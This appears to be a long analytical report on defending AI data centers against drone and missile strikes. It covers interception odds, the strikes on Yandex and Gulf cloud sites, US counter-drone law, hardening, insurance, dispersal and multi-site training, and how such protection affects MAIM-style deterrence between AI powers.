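The two kinds of attack require different protection. A Shahed carries a heavy charge that a wall may not withstand, but its long flight gives defenders time to shoot it down. Small FPV drones like those in Operation Spiderweb leave little time for interception, but their charges are light, so strengthening the building could help much more.

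### Thirty drones against one site

Suppose 30 drones fly at a data center and the defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average, three get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 30, the defenders would need a 0.95^(1/30), or about 99.8%, chance of stopping each drone.

| Chance of stopping each drone | Average number that get through, out of 30 | Chance that none of 10 gets through | Chance that none of 30 gets through | Chance that none of 100 gets through |
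|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 35% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 0.06 | 98% | 94% | 82% |

No single weapon comes close to stopping 99.8% of drones, but several layers of defense together might. If each layer stops 80% of the drones that reach it, three layers let through 0.8% and four let through 0.16%. Against 30 drones, three layers have a 79% chance of stopping them all, and four have a 95% chance.

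This assumes that interceptions are independent, but in real engagements they aren't, partly because defenders run out of interceptors. Suppose the site has 20 interceptors ready, each with a 90% chance of hitting. Against 20 drones, two get through on average. Against 30, the last ten face no defense, so an average of 12 get through. Russia has often accepted the loss of more than 75% of its drones to overwhelm Ukraine's defenses, according to CSIS.

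Drones in one wave also face the same weather, crews and equipment faults, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A defense that stops 98% of drones on nine nights out of ten, but only 18% on the tenth because a radar is down, still stops 90% on average. Its chance of stopping all 30 drones in a wave is about 49%, compared with 4% if each drone independently had a 90% chance of being stopped, but on the bad night about 25 get through. A defense with a high average can therefore stop every drone on many nights and still fail badly on a few, and an attacker who can strike repeatedly can keep trying until one of those failures occurs.

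A hit is also not always a clean success, as the fires from falling debris at Ryazan showed.

### The record in Ukraine and Russia

Interception rates can change within weeks. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks how many long-range drones Russia launched each week and how many Ukraine stopped. In the week of May 11, Russia launched 2,500, and Ukraine shot down a high share of them. By then, Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 aircraft of various types.

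Russia then switched part of its drone production to jet-powered models. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall in June. Interceptors that could catch a Geran-2 were too slow for the new models. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for not anticipating this.

Speed also costs the attacker money, since a jet-powered Geran is estimated to cost several times as much as the old one. Stopping one costs from $2,000 to $4 million depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save*. The figures come from the foundation of Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, so they may be biased toward the cheaper weapons. Interceptors bought for a data center in the spring of 2026 could have been outdated by the summer, while the building should last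 for decades.

Russia's data centers had much thinner defenses. Videos of the October attacks on Yandex show small-arms fire aimed at the drones, probably from mobile teams or automatic turrets, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026). The shooting did not save the sites. Pro-war commentators accused Yandex of inaction and even sabotage, but Meduza rejects the charge, noting that officials had discussed protection with companies before the strikes. It concludes that Russia has the resources for layered drone defense only around Moscow, and that guns at a single data center or factory cannot repel a massed strike.

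The strikes fit that judgment. All three Yandex data centers that Ukraine hit were outside the Moscow region, and it did not hit the two closest to the capital. This is modest evidence, because Ukraine may have chosen its targets for other reasons, such as the supercomputers. The June attacks on Moscow's refinery also showed that the city's defenses can be breached.

### Governments hand the job to owners

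A few weeks before the strikes on Yandex, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately, including against drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the decree covers energy, telecommunications, transport and utilities, and that Russian media expected it to affect data centers that serve banks and government agencies.

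The decree made owners responsible for a problem they could only partly solve. In June, CEPA reported that Russian business associations were still seeking permission to buy their own air defense systems, a right Ukrainian companies already had. Without that permission, a company can put up nets but depends on the army for the rest of its protection. *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) reports that even Yandex's remaining sites were to be protected with the Defense Ministry's help.

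Most of the known response in the Gulf since March has come from armies rather than cloud companies. There is little public evidence that anyone has installed air defenses at a particular data center there, although soon after the first strikes analysts expected this to happen. Kutuzov quotes some of them, including Noah Sylvia of RUSI, who said data centers can't be hidden "but you can put air defense systems on them". Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor at Aalto University in Finland, thought large operators might pay for air defense much as shipping companies arm themselves against pirates.

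The newest campuses are harder to defend because of their size. A square campus with the ten square miles first planned for Stargate UAE would have a perimeter of about 20 kilometers, far too long for a few guns to cover. The owner also cannot move a campus out of danger, as the United States did in October with B-1 bombers based in Britain. The Council on Foreign Relations, which makes that comparison, concludes that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably promise their Gulf customers that the disruptions won't happen again.

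In August, Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up backed by Y Combinator, announced interceptor drones for data centers, airports and power grids. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes sealed containers on the client's land, from which a drone launches automatically when sensors identify a threat. One model is a quadcopter for slow targets nearby, and the other has a turbine engine for fast targets farther away. Both navigate by camera, so jamming should not stop them. The company planned trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026. However, private customers in the United States would have trouble using the product legally.

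### Who may stop a drone in the United States

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and shooting one down without authority may be a federal crime, even if it is hovering over the data center's roof. Jamming it may break communications law, and taking over its controls may count as computer hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains these limits and their exceptions.

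Since 2018 Congress has allowed trained officers of the Justice and Homeland Security departments to stop dangerous drones. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended the power to state, local and tribal police and to prison authorities. The rule that puts it into practice took effect on July 1, 2026:

| Who | Detecting and tracking | Jamming, seizing or shooting down |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized federal officers | Yes | Yes, against a credible threat |
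| Police with online certification | Yes | No, even in an emergency |
| Police who have taken a two-week FBI course | Yes | Yes, against a credible threat |
| Data center owners and their guards | Yes, with radar, cameras and microphones; doubtful with radio receivers | No clear authority |

A data center could therefore ask the local police to protect it, but few officers are certified to do so. By July 1, the FBI's training center in Alabama, the only one that can certify them, had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, little more than one per state. It had given priority to cities hosting World Cup matches. Police departments cannot use contractors instead, because only their own officers and employees can be certified.

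The procedure also suits a planned event better than a surprise attack. Police must file notice at least 30 days before an operation to stop drones and submit a signed plan at least seven days before, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Once they switch on their equipment, they normally have five minutes to notify air traffic control. An agency that knowingly skips such steps risks a fine of up to $100,000. An infrastructure site can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year, which would help a data center considerably, but only if certified officers were there when the drones came.

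Even detecting drones carries some legal risk. The rule lists radar, cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors as needing no special authority, but it doesn't mention receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warn in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* that owners may stop using such receivers for fear of breaking wiretap law. They want the government to state that collecting a drone's position and speed is legal.

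The Federal Aviation Administration's *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), proposed in May, would let operators of fixed sites apply directly for a ban on drone flights overhead. At the time, a private company needed a government sponsor to get one, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Eligible sectors include information technology (DroneLife, 2026). A ban would not stop an attacker, but it would keep most innocent drones away, so guards could treat the remaining ones as suspicious.

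A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would go further and let private operators stop drones after federal training and certification, CBS News reported. A House bill, U.S. Congress' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), has the same name. Cotton's bill singles out nuclear plants, important substations and grid control centers, according to Commercial UAV News, so data center operators might have to argue for inclusion. A report to Congress required by the SAFER SKIES Act is due this month, one year after the act became law. It must consider how to extend counter-drone powers to infrastructure owners if the police cannot fully protect them, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

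Counter-drone defenses call for caution because a guard who shoots at a drone may hit a house or a passenger aircraft, and a jammer may cut off an ambulance's radio. In November, federal agencies signed a memorandum on countering drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

In August, France's parliament allowed approved infrastructure operators and their contractors to detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites. Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reported that the technology was advancing faster than the rules on who may use it, and that companies were still unsure who would be liable if a falling drone injured someone.

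### Screens, walls and fire doors

Hardening works without warning or permission to fire. A wall protects a data center at any hour, even when the radar is down, so it isn't subject to the failures that can disable an entire air defense at once. Hardening also helps if it reduces the damage from each hit, even when it doesn't stop the drone completely.

The simplest measure is a screen that makes a drone explode before it reaches anything valuable. Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke. In August workers began putting up frames for netting around electrical sites in Moscow, according to Antoniuk. The head of RUVDS, a Russian hosting company, said some data centers had started strengthening protection around their outdoor equipment. He expected construction costs to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay the difference.

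Screens offer limited protection. In a leaked document, the Russian oil company Rosneft admitted that many of these defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. A net may stop a small FPV drone, but a Shahed carries a much larger charge that can do damage from some distance. Outdoor cooling equipment needs free airflow, so the owner cannot seal it in a concrete box.

Fire-resistant walls and doors limit the damage after a hit by dividing a building into compartments, so that a fire burns out one room instead of the whole hall. Keeping smoke out of the other rooms may matter almost as much as containing the fire. Soot was the main worry of the specialists whose views Meduza published in its coverage of Yandex. Separate air supplies for each compartment, and dampers that close when they detect smoke, would reduce that risk. So would liquid cooling in closed pipes, which the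 newest AI chips need anyway. Compartments can also contain the water from firefighting, which added to the damage at Amazon's sites.

These measures are all ordinary building practice, and many are worth having in peacetime because electrical fires are far more common than drone attacks. But they take up space, so engineers who want to pack chips as densely as possible may resist them.

Thicker structures are a bigger step. The largest data center in Belarus, which the company beCloud opened in 2016, has outer walls of aerated concrete 400 millimeters thick and a roof on reinforced concrete slabs at least as thick. *Хоть под землю провались*, Leonid Konik's 2026 editorial for the Russian trade publication ComNews, compares it to a bunker. The comparison fits the roof better than the walls, because aerated concrete is a light, porous material that builders use largely for insulation. Still,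 the building shows that an ordinary company could order a heavy structure a decade ago without anyone considering it extravagant. If Poznansky and Sand are right about small charges, such a roof would do well against FPV drones. It might not stop a Shahed, and it probably would not stop a large missile.

Nobody has published a reliable price for hardening an AI data center. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data center typically costs $44 billion, of which about $14 billion goes to everything other than computing hardware. If hardening raised that $14 billion by 10%, it would add $1.4 billion, or about 3% of the total.

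Delay could cost as much. If hardening adds three months to construction while $30 billion of chips with a five-year useful life sit in storage, the owner loses about $1.5 billion of their value. In a race, the three months may matter more than the money, which helps explain why developers have built quickly and with light structures. Adding protection at the design stage should be cheaper than closing a working hall to rebuild its roof.

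### Going underground

Several data centers already operate underground, including one in a former mine at Lefdal in Norway that uses fjord water for cooling. Tens of meters of rock would stop any drone now in service. Reusing a mine avoids much of the digging, so it might take less time than Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for an underground site.

But few mines are near a gigawatt of spare power. An underground campus of Abilene's size would also need large pipes or shafts to the surface to remove its heat, and either a lot of cold water or rows of cooling machines outdoors. Its power lines would come in from outside as well. The rock would protect the chips, the most expensive part, better than the power and cooling needed to run them. Protecting the chips would still be useful, because the owner could move intact chips to another site.

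A government that wanted to protect a small, vital share of its compute might reasonably use an existing tunnel. Hardening above ground looks more practical for the largest training clusters while their record size keeps growing so fast.

### War-risk insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so data center owners need separate war-risk cover to insure against drone strikes. The price of that cover in the Gulf has risen since March, which the Council on Foreign Relations takes as a sign that the region will remain risky for data centers even after the war with Iran ends.

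Insuring a one-gigawatt campus worth $44 billion against attack would cost $440 million a year at an annual premium of 1% of its value, or $44 million at 0.1%. The rate depends on how likely insurers think an attack is, so a threat can make it more expensive to build in a region even if nobody carries it out. Lenders may require this insurance, and a project that cannot get it at an affordable price may have to seek a government guarantee.

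Insurance pays for new chips but doesn't speed up their delivery. It covers only the losses named in the policy, which may not include those of the owner's customers. Russian companies have shifted some of that risk onto their customers. In July, Konik notes, Wildberries and Ozon, the country's big online marketplaces, added drone strikes to the events for which they accept no liability. Yandex did the same three months later.

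## Dispersal, backups and moving the machines

An owner that cannot stop every drone can spread its machines and data across more sites. Dispersal can protect stored data, the services that people use, and the ability to train a new AI model, but each needs something different to survive an attack.

| What the owner wants to keep | What protects it | What does not protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data and model weights | A copy that the same attack cannot reach | Spare computers |
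| Services such as payments or a chatbot | Spare capacity at other sites, with current data already there | A backup that nobody can run |
| The ability to train a new model | Enough connected chips at the surviving sites | A copy of the weights alone |

Yandex lost some of its customers' data in October 2026, although it says its supercomputers survived. Maxim Gorshenin, a technology expert interviewed in BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* (2026), said that keeping 10% of computing capacity in reserve does not guarantee that data will survive.

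### Why availability zones fail together

Cloud companies designed availability zones to limit the damage from accidents. Amazon keeps the zones in a region many kilometers apart so that a fire or flood at one is unlikely to reach the next. It also keeps them within 100 kilometers of each other, close enough for a bank to record every payment in two zones at once without a noticeable delay.

Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that all three break down in the same month is one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of war that month, and that in a war each zone has a 50% chance of being hit. The chance of losing all three is then about one in 800, more than a thousand times as high. Better generators would barely change that figure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the war.

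Iran's strikes disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE within a day. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what services spread over several zones are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The Bahrain and UAE regions are hundreds of kilometers apart, but Iran attacked both. A Bahraini company that kept its only backup in the UAE would have had both copies of its data within Iran's reach.

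Using several cloud companies doesn't solve this problem if their data centers are all in the same country. Meduza reported that after the third strike on its data centers, Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with Selectel, K2Cloud or VK Cloud. Later in October, drones attacked a VK data center in the Leningrad region, according to a headline on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

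### Copies of data and weights

Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, but it says customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. At least one copy of their data was evidently stored somewhere the drones had not destroyed.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Meduza treats the 2.84% figure as a share of everything in Yandex Cloud, and so estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) treats it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller. Yandex did not explain its calculation, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026).

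Before the strikes, Yandex customers had to turn on backups themselves. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex now turns them on by default for every new virtual machine (a software-defined computer that a customer rents). Customers can still decline, and the terms of the service have not changed. The new default will probably help most with customers who had never thought about backups, but older machines without backups stay unprotected unless their owners turn them on.

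Ukraine had prepared for the same danger before Russia's full-scale invasion. In February 2022 its parliament changed the law so that government data could leave the country. Amazon then carried copies of tax records, land registers and other state databases abroad on suitcase-sized storage devices. Other countries that require banks and agencies to keep their data at home would have to make a similar change, preferably before a war.

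Model weights are much easier to copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Resuming an interrupted training run also requires the saved running averages that guide each adjustment to the weights, which might bring the total to 14 terabytes. An ordinary ten-gigabit connection could send that to another continent in about three hours. By Meduza's estimate, Yandex's customers lost about 7,000 times as much data.

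Every extra copy of the weights is also another target for spies. A developer can encrypt the copies and keep the keys elsewhere, but someone must be able to retrieve both after an attack. A government that fears theft more than drone strikes may be better off with two or three well-guarded copies than with twenty.

### Spare capacity for services

A service can move only to computers that have room for it. If a company has six equal data centers and wants to keep everything running after losing one, it can use at most five-sixths (83%) of its total capacity, so a 10% reserve would not be enough. To survive the loss of three, it has to leave half its capacity idle. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of six data centers, but Ukraine hit three.

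That much idle equipment is expensive, so an owner will usually decide in advance what to switch off. Payments and email could keep running while less urgent work stops. An AI company could likewise move chips from research to its chatbot, but the attack would still slow its research.

Since the strikes, Yandex has been spreading its cloud over new independent locations in the Russian regions, and ServerNews reports that their number is growing. The company keeps the locations secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. These sites are probably easier to hide than a giant AI campus, since a few racks in an existing building don't need rows of cooling machines visible to satellites. Employees and suppliers may still reveal where the sites are.

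Russian demand for foreign cloud services has risen sharply since the strikes, the Russian technology site CNews reported in November, even though Russia's internet shutdowns could well cut customers off from them. Yandex has had servers in Kazakhstan since 2024, and VK has two availability zones there. Ukraine could not strike those without attacking a country that is not at war with it, so their location may protect them better than physical barriers would.

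### Training at several sites

Training is the hardest of these activities to disperse because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In each step of a typical run, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates how every weight in the model should change. The groups then average their results so they all start the next step with the same model. Within a group, chips that share a single calculation exchange partial results far more often.

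Distance causes two kinds of delay, one of which is the signal's travel time. Light in a fiber-optic cable takes about five milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers. If chips that far apart had to exchange partial results 1,000 times in a row during one step, they would spend five seconds waiting. Developers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges inside one building and send only averaged results between sites.

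The other delay comes from the amount of data. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights and each step takes 20 seconds of calculation. Each site has to send about two terabytes per step. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, that takes 40 seconds, twice as long as the calculation.

| How the two sites exchange results | Share of the run spent sending data |
|---|---|
| After every step, 400-gigabit link | 67% |
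| After every step, link 50 times as fast | 4% |
| After every 500 steps, 400-gigabit link | 0.4% |
| After every 500 steps, with data compressed to a quarter of its size | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the chips sit idle while data travels. Better software lets them start the next calculation during that time, which reduces the time lost.

The best-known way to exchange results less often is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In the researchers' experiments, eight groups of chips did about as well as with constant exchange while communicating 500 times less. The method also worked well when some groups dropped out partway through, which an owner under attack would need. But the largest model in those experiments had only 400 million weights. The longer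 the sites train apart, the more their copies differ, and combining them may waste some of the work.

Others have since applied the idea to much larger models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with ten billion weights, on computers spread over three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when they were all in the United States. One of the largest training runs over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, finished in early 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Judging from those figures, its training took roughly a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

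The leading developers have done far larger runs at more than one site, over private networks. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra, its top model of 2023, across several data centers, with the averaging step running between them. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Neither company said how far apart the data centers were, which matters because a few in one metropolitan area would offer little protection against a wave of drones. Microsoft has linked AI campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,100 kilometers apart, with dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same training run.

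Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across sites. Most of the chips generate attempts and need only occasional updates to the model's weights. As developers use more of their compute for this kind of training, an attack on one site should become less disruptive.

The technical obstacles to dispersal look smaller than they did when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their proposal. But no developer is known to have kept a leading training run going after suddenly losing one of its sites, and software that works in a planned test may still fail during an attack.

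### The pull toward single campuses

Splitting a one-gigawatt campus into ten 100-megawatt sites would require ten power connections, ten cooling systems and ten crews for security and repairs. If the split added 20% to the campus's $14 billion cost, excluding computing hardware, the owner would pay another $2.8 billion. If training also ran 10% slower, the loss would be equivalent to leaving $3 billion worth of hardware idle.

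Limited power is one reason to disperse chips, since a local grid may be able to supply 100 megawatts years before it can supply a gigawatt. In 2025 Epoch AI sketched a ten-gigawatt training cluster spread over about two dozen American sites, mainly as a way around power shortages, and judged it feasible. A developer might therefore disperse its chips for commercial reasons and unintentionally make them harder to attack.

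So far, the largest campuses keep growing anyway. Colossus 2 and Abilene each have computing capacity equivalent to a million or more H100s, and Meta has planned a campus in Louisiana that could eventually use five gigawatts. As long as one site can hold the largest training run, a developer in a race has little reason to slow the run by spreading it across several sites to protect against an attack that may never happen.

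### One campus or ten sites

Suppose a developer needs 100 days to train a model on one large campus. Spreading the same chips across ten smaller sites would make training 10% slower. On day 50 an attacker disables three sites, and repairs take 180 days. With either layout, the developer has a recent copy of the weights somewhere safe.

| Arrangement | Finish without an attack | Finish after the attack |
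|---|---|---|
| One campus, completely disabled | Day 100 | Day 280 |
| One campus that loses only 30% of its chips | Day 100 | Day 121 |
| Ten sites, three of them disabled | Day 111 | Day 137 |

If an attack would shut down the whole campus, dispersal adds 11 days to the run when there is no attack and saves 143 days when there is one. The ten sites can therefore be expected to finish sooner than the campus if the chance of such an attack during the run is higher than about 7%. Few American developers would have estimated the chance to be that high in 2026, but a developer in the Gulf might have.

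In the middle row, a campus that keeps 70% of its chips running finishes before the ten sites do, so dispersal is not always better. The outcome depends on whether a few hits can shut down the whole campus at once, for example by cutting a shared power supply. Separate power and cooling for each building might give the owner much of the benefit of dispersal while keeping the chips close together.

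Ten sites are clearly better for stored data. Suppose the attacker disables three of them without knowing where the copies are, and each disabled site loses its data for good. A file with one copy has a 3 in 10 chance of being destroyed. With copies at two sites the chance falls to 1 in 15, and with copies at three, to 1 in 120.

The example also assumes that the attacker can still disable only three sites. Smaller sites may have weaker defenses, since the owner has to divide its interceptors and guards among ten places. An attacker who needed 30 drones for a campus might need only five for each small site.

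### Moving the machines

After the attacks, Yandex moved its surviving supercomputers to other buildings, which was a cheaper remedy. A source close to the company, cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), said the supercomputers do not form a single cluster. At eight chips per server, they fill fewer than 500 servers, which a small fleet of trucks could carry.

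The same move would be a huge undertaking for Colossus 2. If its newer chips each count as about 2.5 H100s, it would have some 6,000 racks, each weighing more than a ton. The new site would need over 600 megawatts of power and the cooling to match. Hardly any developer has an empty building with that capacity, so the surviving chips would probably have to be split among many sites that each have a little room. There they could run services and experiments long before anyone could connect them into one training cluster again.

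### The revision of the UAE campus

The UAE appears to be the first country to redesign a giant AI project because of drone and missile attacks. It had planned a single five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but four people familiar with the project told Reuters in September 2026 that it will now probably become a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

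Stargate UAE is the first phase of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, though people often use the name for the whole campus. The phase is due to go ahead at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. The site was risky even before Iran threatened the data center by name, because it is near an air base that hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

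Officials are considering underground buildings for the rest of the project and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

All of this comes from anonymous sources. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review". Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule.

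The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan eight to ten gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. The original plan for the campus would have put at least half of that in one place. The new plan would keep a fifth of the campus's capacity at the first site and spread out the rest. Dispersal should help against a raid by a few drones, but much less in a long war, because the whole country is within range of Iranian weapons.

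### Underground, remote and orbital sites

An analyst who spoke to The National (2026) expects the threat from Iran to lead to underground data centers in the Gulf. He also said Ukraine had doubled its data center capacity while under Russian attack. If he is right, heavy bombardment does not necessarily stop a country from building data centers, although Ukraine's are tiny compared with an AI campus.

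The seabed is a more unusual hiding place. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed cylinder with 864 servers into the sea off Orkney in Scotland. When it raised the cylinder two years later, fewer of the servers had failed than in a comparable group on land. Microsoft has since ended the project. A Chinese company has put commercial data center modules on the seabed off Hainan. Repairs are difficult underwater, and none of these sites is nearly as large as a large training cluster.

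Drones can't reach orbit, though some countries have missiles that can destroy satellites. In May 2025 China launched twelve satellites meant to process data in space. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip, which it used to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. A million-chip cluster in orbit would need enormous solar panels and similarly large radiators to get rid of its heat.

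## How protection changes the credibility of the threat

Interceptors, thick roofs and scattered sites make an attack on an AI project less likely to succeed. They therefore weaken mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), if the threat of attack was deterring anyone. Many strategists doubt that it was, and they disagree about whether safer data centers would make a war between the leading AI powers more or less likely.

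### A simple model of the threat

Suppose a government is deciding whether to press on with a dangerous AI project. Let w be the chance that a rival strikes, s the chance that the strike succeeds, D the loss that a successful strike causes, and G the gain from pressing on undisturbed. The threat deters the government only if

w × s × D > G.

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If G is 10, D is 30 and s is 0.6, then w has to exceed 10/18, or about 0.56. If protection halves s to 0.3, even a strike that is certain to happen has an expected loss of only 9, which is less than G, so no value of w is enough.

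The threat works only if D is larger than G. A strike that merely cancels the gain leaves the government where it would have been if it had stopped, so the threat gives it no reason to stop. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization, raised this objection in March 2025. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes their argument that a government loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. In the example, the lost gain accounts for 10 of the 30. The other 20 has to come from further losses, such as the ruined hardware, the interrupted services and the war that might follow. A strike that only delays the project takes away less than the whole gain, and one wave of strikes on American data centers would probably cause a delay of less than a year.

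Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that races anyway, because that government has to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research. In the model, if protection costs 3, G falls from 10 to 7, and with s at 0.3 the threat works again once w exceeds 0.78. But a cost of 3 represents an expensive kind of protection. Ordinary hardening might add only a few percent to the price of a campus, while burying the campus could cost enough to matter.

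Protection also lowers w, because the rival expects to gain less from striking. Let B be the rival's benefit from a successful strike and K what it expects to lose by striking, mostly through retaliation. The rival strikes if s × B is greater than K. Suppose B is 20 and the threatened government, which does not know K, thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16. With s at 0.6, the rival strikes if K is below 12, so w is 12/16, or 0.75.

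| Protection | s | w | D | Expected loss (w × s × D) | Does it deter, with G = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.75 | 30 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Modest | 0.5 | 0.63 | 30 | 9.4 | No |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.38 | 30 | 3.4 | No |
| Dispersal that cuts D and B by a third | 0.6 | 0.50 | 20 | 6.0 | No |

Halving s now cuts the expected loss to a quarter, and the threat fails if s drops below about 0.52. Dispersal has a similar double effect, since a strike that destroys less is also less worth carrying out. But dispersal doesn't reduce the part of D that comes from a wider war, so assuming that it cuts D by a third may be optimistic.

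In this model, the government makes one decision and the rival responds once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead treats the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a broad range of important tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

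### Fear of retaliation

A government that bombs a nuclear-armed rival may suffer far more than it would by losing an AI race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr considers the threat of such strikes not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller expects American nuclear and conventional forces to do much to discourage large strikes on American data centers. An attack below some level of violence would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance where that level is. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might happily give up its own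 data centers to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The leader would have to threaten something the rival values more, and such a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would also hurt the leader.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defense. They expect governments to accept this view as the stakes become clear, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also want states to start low on the escalation ladder, so that a rival has time to back down before anyone fires a missile.

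Calling a strike self-defense is a better answer for cyberattacks than for drones. It reduces the risk of retaliation only if the victim agrees, and a government that regards its AI project as peaceful will not. Russia's restraint after the attacks on its data centers is weak evidence of how a country at peace would respond, because Russia was already fighting Ukraine. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney similarly thinks that attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan.

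How much a rival will risk also depends on what it thinks superintelligence can do. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, because nuclear forces can move, hide and use decoys, and nobody could test the whole attack beforehand. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart.

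If the skeptics are right, both G and B are smaller than MAIM assumes. A smaller G makes the leader easier to deter, but a smaller B gives the rival less reason to risk a war, so deterrence could become stronger or weaker overall. Mueller notes that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more than whether they are right.

### Unclear triggers

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern this trigger, or "red line". The dangerous action must be impossible without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to see when someone crosses it, and the threatening state must be able to explain the line clearly.

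Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because the same systems could do acceptable work one day and start improving themselves the next. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. New abilities also tend to arrive together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, even if its developer didn't intend it.

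Hendrycks and Khoja say a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also rely on vague words like "reasonable". If talks fail to make the limits clear, a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

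The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because a vague red line is more useful against a sudden act than against a trend. A blackout happens on a particular day and everybody notices it, whereas research is automated gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to object.

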